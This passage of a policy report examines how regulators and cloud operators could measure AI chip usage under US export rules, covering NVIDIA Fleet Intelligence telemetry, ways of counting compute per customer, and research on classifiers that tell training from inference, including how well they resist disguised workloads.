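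Under the default settings in NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent sends readings, events, health checks and machine information every minute, updates the inventory every hour and runs attestation once a day. In attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity and firmware, which an NVIDIA server then checks. The agent keeps its own copy of readings and events for 24 hours by default. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an older manual, gives a default retention period of 365 days for the cloud service, which the customer can change. An auditor who arrived two years after a job might therefore find no telemetry unless the licence had required a longer one.

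The operator can also stop sending any of the four kinds of data, exclude individual groups of signals or lengthen the interval between readings from a minute to a day. NVIDIA's sample configuration excludes the profiling component, whose name refers to DCGM's detailed activity counters, including the one for matrix units. An operator can have a legitimate reason to exclude it, since DCGM's use of these counters conflicts with some of NVIDIA's tools for tuning software. A licence condition would therefore have to specify the signals and the intervals, because an operator could otherwise run Fleet Intelligence as required and still not record matrix-unit activity.

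At launch, the service covered the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chip generations. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.4 added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, which include the A100 and L40. According to NVIDIA's launch post, only Blackwell and Vera Rubin support attestation. The H100 is a Hopper chip, and so is the H200, which BIS may now license for China. For both, the service can collect telemetry but can't offer the same cryptographic check of the chip's identity.

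Fleet Intelligence works with any scheduler, and NVIDIA's guides describe readings for each machine rather than for each job. The release notes mention separate alert rules for cloud providers and their tenants, so the service can evidently link some machines to a tenant's organisation. However, the guides don't describe a field for the tenant's headquarters or parent company, which the Remote Access Rule depends on. To produce usage records, the operator would still have to combine the readings with its own scheduling and billing data.

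### Location, and who receives the data

Fleet Intelligence groups machines into "compute zones", which the older manual describes as machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, a state or a country. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes the zone as an optional label that the customer can set when enrolling a machine and later overwrite or clear. If the agent sends no zone, NVIDIA's *Inventory* lists the machine as "Unassigned". A zone called "Johor" therefore means that the customer has said the server is in Johor.

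NVIDIA has also worked on estimating location independently. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, citing Reuters, described software that infers the country from attestation data and from the delay in a chip's communication with NVIDIA's servers. The software was due to be available on Blackwell chips first. An NVIDIA official told reporters that the estimate would be about as precise as those of other internet-based location services, according to The American Bazaar. The release notes for version 1.9 mention location fields for machines and compute zones but don't explain how the service fills them, so some locations in the dashboard may not come from a measurement.

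Press accounts disagree about whether NVIDIA sees this information. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that NVIDIA can see whether its chips appear in forbidden regions. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reported that the tool doesn't require customers to share location data with NVIDIA or the US government by default.

NVIDIA's documents settle most of the question:

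- Before a customer enrols a machine, the agent sends nothing to the service. Unenrolling stops the export again.
- After enrolment, the agent by default sends its data to a service that NVIDIA hosts, as NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* confirms. NVIDIA's servers therefore hold the readings, the inventory and any compute zone the customer entered.
- NVIDIA also gathers anonymous data about faults across all the installations, to improve its predictions of failures.
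- The documents describe no automatic transfer to BIS.

Both press accounts are partly right. Customers don't have to declare a location by default, but NVIDIA holds any location data that an enrolled customer's machines send. It is unclear from the documents whether NVIDIA's staff may look up a particular customer's machines to enforce export rules, which would depend on NVIDIA's policies and contracts. According to Infobae, an NVIDIA spokesperson said earlier that regulators who wanted data would contact the users directly.

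A customer that wants to show its data to a regulator can download a signed inventory report, which NVIDIA's *Reports* recommends for audits and regulatory compliance. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* says that each entry records when the machine was enrolled and, if the customer has removed it, when that happened. NVIDIA's signature shows that the service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. But the customer can restrict the report to certain compute zones, groups or tags, so a regulator would need to know which selection the report covers. Because the report is an inventory, it could help BIS count chips but not find out which tenant used them.

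An operator could in principle give a regulator more direct access. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* API reference lists access keys with separate scopes for viewing inventory, reports and alerts. Since version 1.6, customers can retrieve all of the service's data through the API. A licence condition could require the operator to give the regulator such a key, if NVIDIA's terms allow it.

### NVIDIA's requirements of November 2026

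Until November 2026, Fleet Intelligence was voluntary. Early that month, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which gives the company considerable leverage. It was unclear whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

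On 30 November, NVIDIA went further and announced that it would require all non-US neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the announcement came the day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in the House of Representatives about chips reaching China. NVIDIA also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

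This is a supplier's commercial requirement. An operator that ignored it might lose access to new chips, but wouldn't violate the EAR for that reason alone. BIS could change this by writing the same requirement into a licence.

According to Infobae, NVIDIA didn't say when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it covers or what would happen to companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid adds that NVIDIA hasn't described how it will check location during audits. The generations covered matter because many of the chips already in data centres are Hopper chips, for which the service has no attestation.

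Reports also differ on who will be able to use the tool to verify the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* says NVIDIA will, whereas Infobae and TecnoAndroid say customers will. The second version fits NVIDIA's documents better, since the customer downloads the signed report.

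NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, NVIDIA also says that it has run hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud, and the November 2025 authorisations for G42 and Humain alone allow the equivalent of up to 70,000 GB300 chips. The published accounts don't break down the Fleet Intelligence total by country or type of company, so it gives little idea of how many of the chips that worry BIS are covered.

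According to Infobae's account of the Bloomberg report, NVIDIA also asked its buyers not to rent more than half of their computing capacity to Chinese companies. Fleet Intelligence could help establish the total capacity, but NVIDIA would need the operator's rental records to work out the Chinese companies' share.

### When the tenant rents the whole machine

In the example of the 256 H100s, the operator runs the scheduler and the software on the servers. But large tenants often prefer to rent "bare metal", where the operator hands over whole servers with administrator rights. The tenant then controls the driver, DCGM and any agent, and can install its own scheduler. A tenant has much the same control when it rents a virtual machine with direct access to the GPUs, because the driver runs inside the virtual machine.

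If the tenant took the same 32 servers as bare metal for a year, the operator's system might contain a single entry with the account, the servers, the dates and the price. During that year the tenant could run thousands of jobs or rent the machines out to other companies. The operator could still use the entry to calculate the aggregate TPP available to the tenant, which is what the Remote Access Rule counts. But it would have no scheduler records for individual jobs or readings of matrix-unit activity.

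Some measurements would still be available from outside the tenant's software. Rack meters record power, and network switches count traffic. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets the operator restart the machine and read its temperature and power even when the main operating system is off. Recent versions of Fleet Intelligence can use this route too. The release notes refer to an "out-of-band" collector, which works without the server's operating system, alongside the ordinary agent. They say it reports the health of GPU firmware components, which does not show what each Tensor Core was doing.

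The operator could require the tenant by contract to run the agent and share the readings, but a tenant with administrator rights could still exclude signals or unenrol the machine with one command. The dashboard charts the percentage of machines online over the previous ten days, so the operator would probably notice if a machine stopped reporting, but couldn't recover readings the agent never took.

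A licence condition would therefore have to treat bare-metal rentals separately. To learn what the tenant did with the chips, BIS would have to bind the tenant as well, or else accept coarser evidence. A rack meter might show that the 32 servers ran at nearly full power all week, but the operator couldn't tell whether the tenant had run one job or five hundred.

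## Measuring how much computing each customer used

A tenant that rents 758 H100s for 90 days can reach 12,000,656 aggregate TPP, holds the chips for about 1.64 million chip-hours and might perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations on them. Lawyers, regulators and journalists call all of these "compute", but they measure different things:

- *Capacity* is the computing power within the tenant's reach at a given moment, in TPP.
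- *Chip-hours* are the number of chips times the hours the tenant held them. The scheduler or the billing system records them.
- *Operations performed*, in FLOP, are the arithmetic the chips did, which an operator has to estimate.

Idle chips add to a customer's chip-hours but add very little to its FLOP count. An hour on NVIDIA's B300 also counts the same in chip-hours as an hour on an H100, although National Law Review puts the B300's total processing performance (TPP) at 54,000, more than three times the H100's.

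### Which quantity each rule uses

The Remote Access Rule bases its threshold on capacity. Jones Day describes the trigger as "accessible computing power", so a tenant could exceed 12,000,000 TPP without running any jobs. The older 50% test probably uses capacity too, though its wording is less clear.

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule used other quantities as well. One licence exception let suppliers ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single recipient, and BIS counted all exporters' shipments towards that total, whichever intermediaries they used. The rule also controlled the weights of certain models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It listed renting out computing power to help train such a model for customers headquartered in certain countries as a red flag. A provider could only have noticed this by estimating the size of a tenant's training run. Under BIS's conditions for universal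 validated end users, a company could fine-tune such a model (train it further) where it couldn't train one from scratch, as long as the fine-tuning used no more than 25% of the original training operations.

| Test | Status | Quantity | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for restricted-country companies | In force | Capacity | Chips available to each tenant, and who the tenant is |
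| More than 50% of a data centre's total compute | In force | Probably capacity | The same, plus the site's full inventory |
| 26,900,000 TPP a year to one recipient | Rescinded | TPP shipped | Shipping records from every supplier |
| Models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Rescinded | FLOP | Estimate for the whole training run |
| Fine-tuning up to 25% of original training | Rescinded | Ratio of two FLOP totals | Estimates for both runs, perhaps from different operators |

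Neither test in force requires a FLOP estimate. But a licence could limit how much computation a Chinese tenant uses instead of how many chips. A FLOP estimate is also a better guide than a chip count to what the tenant could have made. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Electric power is a cruder measure. National Law Review notes that BIS's May 2025 guidance pointed exporters towards data centres above 10 megawatts. The 95 servers that put a tenant over the current threshold would draw only about one megawatt, so an exporter that looked only at large sites could miss them.

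### NVIDIA's reported limit on Chinese customers

The choice of quantity also matters for a limit NVIDIA has reportedly set. Infobae describes it as a request that buyers rent no more than half of their computing *capacity* to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, citing the Financial Times, says that at least 51% of an operator's *services* must go to non-Chinese firms. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* refers to 51% of *revenue*.

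Suppose an operator rents 450 of its 1,000 H100s to Chinese tenants, giving them 45% of capacity. If the Chinese tenants rent their chips all month and other customers rent the remaining 550 for half the month, their share of chip-hours is 62%. If all 1,000 chips are instead rented all month but the Chinese tenants pay 30% more per chip, their share of revenue is about 52%. The operator would comply with the limit if it applied to capacity, but not if it applied to chip-hours or revenue.

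No published text shows which version is right. NVIDIA's sales staff and regional managers reportedly passed on the limit by word of mouth, for new contracts worldwide. NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied the report when AFP asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

NVIDIA's limit differs from BIS's 50% test, although the percentages are similar. NVIDIA's limit appears to cover all of an operator's Chinese customers together, while BIS's test is whether a restricted-country company is the main user of a data centre. If an operator had only one site and two unrelated Chinese tenants each had 30% of it, the operator would exceed NVIDIA's limit, but neither tenant would be the main user under BIS's test.

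### Estimating FLOP from the hardware

An operator that knows how many chips a tenant used, and for how long, can estimate the operations performed:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is in operations per second, at the bit length the job used. Utilisation here means the share of that peak arithmetic rate that the chips achieved, and time is in seconds. For 758 H100s at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 40% utilisation, the first three terms give

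758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second.

Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed, the tenant would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A company just over BIS's threshold could do a lot of useful work, but it would have far less computing than the largest training runs use.

The answer changes in direct proportion to utilisation and roughly doubles if the job uses 8-bit numbers:

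| Bit length and utilisation | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 772 |
| 16-bit, 30% | 1.7 × 10^24 | 515 |
| 16-bit, 40% | 2.3 × 10^24 | 386 |
| 16-bit, 50% | 2.9 × 10^24 | 309 |
| 8-bit, 40% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 193 |

The 8-bit figure is probably somewhat high, because training programs usually keep some steps at 16 bits or more. If an auditor didn't know the bit length and knew only that utilisation was between 20% and 50%, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24, a factor of five.

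The "GPU utilisation" on a dashboard is the wrong figure for this formula. It was 98% in the previous section's sample record, which would give 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the 90 days, nearly two and a half times the estimate at 40%. Matrix-unit activity, which was 41% in the same record, is a better but still approximate substitute. By that measure, the sample job's 256 chips performed about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in six and a half hours, assuming 16-bit numbers.

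Dividing a chip's TPP by 16 gives the correct peak rate for the H100 but not for every chip. The B300's TPP comes from its 4-bit rate, so dividing it by 16 gives 3,375 trillion operations a second, about one and a half times the dense 16-bit rate of the version in NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers. For TPP itself, the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad warns companies in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) not to rely on headline peaks or approximate figures from the internet. It advises them to keep their calculations and the sources of the specifications so that somebody else can check each step.

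### Estimating FLOP from the model

For a language model, there is a second method that needs no hardware data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what the 758 H100s can do in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

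This estimate doesn't depend on utilisation or bit length. But the operator rarely knows the size of a tenant's model or how much text it processed, so the tenant would have to declare both. The method is most useful as a check on the hardware estimate. If a tenant says it trained a model that needed 10^23 FLOP, but its chips performed 2 × 10^24, it still has to explain 95% of the computing.

Developers rarely publish enough to compare the two methods, but Meta did for its open model Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's documentation also reports 30.84 million H100-hours and utilisation of 38–43%, from which the hardware formula gives 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 10–25% more. Restarts and slow periods may explain part of the gap. This is only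 one case, and Meta was measuring its own cluster, so a regulator's estimates may not be as close.

Some differences between the hardware total and the formula's estimate are predictable. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If a program recalculates all of them, the chips do about eight operations per parameter and token, a third more than the formula gives. The hardware total also includes failed runs and small experiments that the tenant might not mention.

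Auditors can also overestimate the training FLOP of "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, putting the larger number into the formula will make the estimate ten times too high.

### One customer behind two accounts

Usage is measured per account, and one company can use several accounts, so even a perfect measurement of one account can miss some of the company's computing. Suppose a company from a restricted country rents 500 of a data centre's 4,000 H100s in its own name and another 300 through a reseller headquartered elsewhere. The records for its own account would cover only 500 of the 800 chips it uses.

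| | Own account | Through the reseller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Aggregate TPP | 7,916,000 | 4,749,600 | 12,665,600 |
| Share of the site | 12.5% | 7.5% | 20% |

The company's own account shows 7.9 million TPP, well below the threshold. Its true total is 12.7 million, and the rule applies to that total because it also covers access through an intermediary (National Law Review, 2026). The older test doesn't catch the company, because the company uses only a fifth of the site.

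More detailed telemetry might not reveal the connection. If the company ran one job across all 800 chips, the operator's network switches would record heavy traffic between two supposedly unrelated accounts, and somebody could ask why. But if it trained a model on the 500 chips and answered users' queries on the 300, the two accounts might exchange hardly any data.

Common ownership causes the same problem without a reseller. Two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent could each rent 400 H100s under different names, and each account would total 6,332,800 TPP. Katten therefore advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each customer *group* across linked sites. To do that, operators need to know which accounts share a parent.

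### Several companies at one data centre

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and AnJie Broad both find the rule unclear on whether an operator must combine the access of restricted-country companies that are unrelated to each other.

Some evidence supports counting each company separately. According to AnJie Broad, a supplier that wants to use the exclusion for recommender systems must report the restricted-country company's name and the total TPP provided to that company. Katten's advice about customer groups also fits this reading. The plural "companies" in some law firms' summaries is only weak evidence for a combined count, because a rule can use the plural and still apply to each company individually. The rule's purpose doesn't settle the question, because BIS might worry about one company's ability to train a large model or about the total computing power available to Chinese companies.

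Adding up accounts can also count the same chip twice. If two unrelated Chinese tenants take turns on the same 700 H100s, one by day and the other by night, each has access to 11,082,400 TPP, and the two accounts add up to 22,164,800. But aggregate TPP is a sum over chips, so the combined count for these 700 should arguably stay at 11,082,400.

An operator that records only a TPP total for each tenant couldn't tell these situations apart. It would also need the serial numbers of the chips each tenant could use and the hours of access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also recommends that companies document how they measure capacity across linked sites. Documenting the method seems sensible for the combined count too, since BIS may later prefer a different method.

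### Work spread over several providers

A company can also rent from several unrelated operators. If it rents 700 H100s from each of four operators, each one sees only 11,082,400 of the company's 44,329,600 TPP. At 40% utilisation, the 2,800 chips could together perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

The rule doesn't appear to add these rentals together unless the sites are linked. AnJie Broad says that even common ownership or a business relationship between data centres isn't enough to link them. Training one model across four unconnected sites would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange results often. But the company could easily run separate experiments at each site, or use all four for inference.

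No single operator could calculate the company's total. A regulator could do so only if all four reported to it and used the same identifier for the customer, such as the registration number of its ultimate parent. The rescinded annual limit on shipments applied across suppliers, but it counted chips delivered to a recipient, so it wouldn't have covered a tenant that never received any.

Chinese companies rent GPUs in more than one region, but the largest deals are so far above the threshold that they don't need careful counting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs in Europe, after the White House said the company had used such chips in Thailand. If they were B200s,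 8,000 would have 288 million TPP, or 24 times the threshold. In a deal of that size, the operator mainly needs to know who the customer is. Accurate totals matter more for customers near the threshold and for those that split their rentals into smaller ones.

### What customer checks add to the measurements

The operator has to use customer checks, contracts and payment records to establish who owns a tenant, because chip counters don't record ownership. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, keeping records, verifying what customers do and helping enforce the rules.

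BIS has since adopted parts of this idea. *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that BIS's January 2026 rule on H200-class chips requires licence applicants to identify their customers' remote end users in listed countries. The Remote Access Rule requires suppliers to collect information on a data centre's customer checks. Neither rule provides a continuous record of each customer's usage, so customers' names and usage measurements can remain in separate files.

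A licence condition could bring them together by requiring each usage record to include the tenant's headquarters, its ultimate parent, and the date the operator last checked both. For a reseller, the operator would also need the names of its customers and the chips assigned to each. In the example with 4,000 H100s, if the reseller listed its customers honestly, the records would show the 300 chips and the other 500 under the same parent, for a total of 12,665,600 TPP.

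Ownership alone may not show who benefits from the work. AnJie Broad suggests asking who requested the training, who decides what the job does and who will get the model. An operator should also find out whether the customer subcontracts or resells the capacity, or pools it with other customers' work. Katten recommends that contracts prohibit resale to restricted countries and give the operator rights to audit, suspend or terminate the service. Those rights would give an operator some leverage over a reseller that refused to name its customers.

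The reseller could still lie or set up a shell company. AnJie Broad notes that a formal declaration from the customer isn't enough if it doesn't explain suspicious facts, and that companies can't protect themselves by choosing not to ask. Usage records can help the operator find such facts. For example, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 300 H100s for a year costs about $5.3 million. If the reseller is a new firm with two employees and no other known business, the operator has good reason to ask where the money comes from.

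## Telling training, inference and other workloads apart

A usage record can show that a tenant ran 300 H100s at full load for a month without showing whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. Researchers have found that they can usually tell which from power readings and chip counters, at least on single chips and small servers. There is much less evidence for large clusters. One exclusion in the Remote Access Rule depends on the distinction between systems that recommend content and systems that generate it, which none of the main experiments tested.

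### Why training and inference look different

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), work out how to correct its parameters (the backward pass), exchange their results and update the parameters. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so activity rises and falls across the whole cluster at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle from published measurements. In its model, a step takes about a second. The chips compute for 55–80% of that time, and their power draw falls by about 30% while they exchange results.

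A service that answers users has no such shared rhythm. The chip first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time. For every token it reads the model's parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with each of them, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. The serving software also adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing.

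Training and inference also differ over days and weeks. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of chips running at or near their rated power for several days to several months, whereas inference varies randomly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% headroom for connecting more servers to the same power supply, compared with about 21% for inference, because chips peak together during training.

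These are only tendencies, because a busy chatbot can keep its chips near full power for weeks, and a training run that keeps crashing can look very irregular.

### How a classifier works

A classifier is a program that assigns a recording to a category. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built one for AI chips in roughly these steps:

1. They ran workloads whose type they knew: 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.
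2. Once a second, they read nine basic NVML counters on each chip, including power, temperature, memory in use and GPU utilisation.
3. They cut the recordings into windows of 30 seconds, so each window holds 270 readings (30 × 9).
4. They reduced each window to *features*. These are summary figures such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals.
5. They fitted a *random forest* to the labelled windows. It consists of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends in a vote for or against training.
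6. They turned the votes into a probability of training and chose a threshold above which the classifier reports it.
7. They tested the classifier on runs that they had held back.

The classifier correctly classified 98.2% of the windows from the held-back runs. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Windows of only five seconds gave almost the same accuracy.

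Whoever uses the classifier can adjust its threshold. A regulator looking for secret training might set it low and accept more false alarms, although monitoring many sites would produce a lot of them. A cloud company would probably set it higher to avoid accusing its customers.

Telling workloads apart depends heavily on the interval between readings. Fleet Intelligence's default of one reading a minute is far too slow for a classifier that works on 30-second windows. Kimpson and colleagues' method, which identifies training by its one-second rhythm, needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

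### What researchers have tested

Early work in this field was about running computers efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) contains monitoring logs from a research cluster, published so that others could study how to operate such systems. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) then provided 3,430 labelled AI jobs from the cluster, which used NVIDIA's older V100 chips. The challenge was to identify which of 26 neural-network designs a job was training, using a minute of readings from seven sensors on the chip.

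Their best result was 93.02%, also with a random forest, on readings from the middle of each job. On the first minute, the same method got only 81.80%, possibly because jobs tend to start by loading and preparing data in similar ways. All the labelled jobs were training, so the challenge couldn't test whether sensor readings can distinguish training from inference. The test set also contained the same 26 designs as the training set, and nobody was trying to hide what they were running.

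Rahman and Tajdari tested more of the conditions an auditor would face. They used nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight GPUs in one server. When they left one GPU model out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy on undisguised workloads was at least 99.4%. When they left out ordinary workloads one at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Both results are encouraging, since an auditor would constantly meet new chips and new AI models.

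Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 instead of using the chip's own counters. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update at the end of each step, which inference lacks. During the update, the chip mostly moves data through memory and draws power in a distinct pattern.

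Gargiulo and Kulp set up the workloads so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A large training run may go longer between updates, so a five-second recording could miss them.

Kimpson and colleagues used a simulation to test the least intrusive measurement, a single power meter for a whole data centre. Their software looks for the rhythm of training in the power readings and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The simulated training data is based on published measurements, but the researchers modelled the inference data themselves and haven't checked it against a real facility.

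| | Tang and colleagues | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Seven on-chip sensors | Nine on-chip counters, once a second | External current probe, 10 million times a second | Facility power meter |
| Hardware | V100 research cluster | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs | One H200 | Simulated data centre |
| Categories | 26 network designs | Training or not | Training, inference, non-AI | Training or inference |
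| Main result | 93.02% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% detection |
| Unseen AI models? | No | Yes | Yes | Random variation in simulated runs |
| Deliberate disguise? | No | 20 families | Four strategies | Eight strategies |

The largest real system in the three recent experiments was a single server with eight GPUs, whereas a tenant just over the Remote Access Rule's threshold would have 95 such servers. Detection may be easier at that scale. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed the power draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for. Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised training at least 99.6% of the time when it ran on several GPUs, but less reliably in the hardest cases on one GPU. But a real data centre runs many jobs at once behind the same meter, which may make detection harder.

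None of the four experiments used records from network switches, although synchronised bursts of traffic between servers ought to be one of the best signs of a large training run.

### When somebody tries to hide training

An operator or tenant can change a training program so that its trace looks less like training. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing such disguises and then retraining their classifier to recognise them. After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. For most kinds of disguise it hadn't been trained on, its detection rate averaged 95.2%. The rate was lowest, at 43–87%, for new disguises by an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings. A regulator would therefore have reason to keep the details of its classifier secret and to update it often.

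Gargiulo and Kulp's probe gave similar results. Their classifier, trained on other disguises, detected at least 99% of training under three of their four disguises. It detected 48–88% under the fourth, and at least 98% when they added a rule designed for that case.

Disguise also makes training less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's strategies reduced training speed by 28–69%, so a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days. The most effective disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations still escaped detection in 13% of runs after a day of monitoring, but in a small-scale test it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

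These overhead figures come from single chips and small models, so they may differ for the largest runs. An operator with plenty of spare capacity might also accept the overhead. But an accurate usage record would still show the extra chip-hours, even if the classifier wrongly labelled the work as inference.

All the results from on-chip counters depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who could send the regulator false readings wouldn't need to disguise the workload.

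### Work that doesn't fit the categories

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. The model produces its attempts by inference, which can use most of the computing. Suppose 80 of a tenant's 100 chips generate attempts and 20 update the model. A classifier that examines each chip separately might correctly label 80 as inference and 20 as training, even though all 100 are part of the same training run. An auditor would need the scheduler's records, or network records of the updated model being sent to the 80 chips, to connect the two groups.

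Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their training runs has no category for reinforcement learning. The nearest equivalent is the disguised training that they mixed with inference. Before being trained on any disguised examples, their classifier detected only 52–60% of such training, which suggests that a classifier could also misclassify ordinary reinforcement learning if it wasn't trained on examples of it.

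Fine-tuning is easier to detect, because it updates parameters in the same way as other training. Gargiulo and Kulp included LoRA, a method that updates only a small fraction of the parameters and leaves a shorter trace. It is much harder to tell whether a run is permitted fine-tuning or part of a larger, prohibited run. Kimpson and colleagues say their method can't make this distinction. In their simulation, fine-tuning repeats its cycle 0.3–0.7 times a second and other training 0.5–1.5 times, so the ranges overlap. An estimate of the total FLOP would be better evidence than the shape of the trace.

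A developer can also use inference on one model to write training text for another. Since no users are waiting, the operator can process the requests in large, regular batches, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that such batches may have a rhythm like that of training. A classifier might therefore mislabel the work as training. Even if it correctly labelled the work as inference, the regulator still wouldn't know what the text was used for.

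Scientific simulations cause a similar problem. A weather model, for instance, advances in repeated steps and exchanges results between chips after each one. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 runs of scientific computing but didn't test simulations on the scale of a large cluster. Kimpson and colleagues' detector responds to any load with the right rhythm, whatever the chips are calculating. Readings of matrix-unit activity might help here, because many simulations need more numerical precision than AI models do and make less use of the Tensor Cores' fast low-precision modes.

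Training can also be spread over several sites. If each site works alone for long periods and only occasionally exchanges results with the others, the sites won't share a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues leave such training out of their study. A classifier at each site might still detect the training there, but it couldn't show that two sites were training the same model. Showing that would give BIS evidence for counting them as linked data centres. To check for it, a regulator could look for jobs that start and stop together and for regular traffic between the sites.

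The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models can now get better results by using more compute during inference, and that fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. Knowing that a cluster runs only inference would then be less reassuring to a regulator.

### Can telemetry show that a system only recommends?

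The Remote Access Rule's exclusion for commercial recommender systems is a good practical test of these methods. A regulator might hope to use telemetry to check an exporter's report that a Chinese tenant uses its chips only to rank, filter or suggest existing content.

Detecting training wouldn't be enough to contradict the report. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney describes recommender systems as trained on consumer preferences, using data such as past purchases and search history, so an honest tenant would do both training and inference. The regulator would need to know what kind of model was involved.

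Traditional recommenders might be fairly easy to recognise. They look up stored numbers for each user and product in very large tables, then do a modest amount of arithmetic to score the products. This should produce heavy memory traffic, low matrix-unit activity and a load that rises and falls with the number of shoppers during the day. But some newer recommenders use the same type of network as language models and choose products one after another, much as a language model chooses words. The counters measure how busy the memory and matrix units are, so their readings could be nearly the same for these recommenders and for language models.

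Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs covered image classification, language models and other tasks such as speech recognition and image generation. None of the four works reports results for recommenders as a category, so their accuracy figures don't show how well a classifier would separate ranking from generation.

The word "exclusively" makes the task harder. If the Chinese retailer in the earlier example, with 2,000 H100s, used 1% of its chip time to write product descriptions with a language model, it would spend 14,400 chip-hours on generation over 30 days. Those 30 days would contain about 173 million 30-second windows across all the chips, of which 1.7 million would be generation. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.06% of the ranking windows, the rate at which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training, would raise about 5.2 million false alarms, three times the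 number of generation windows.

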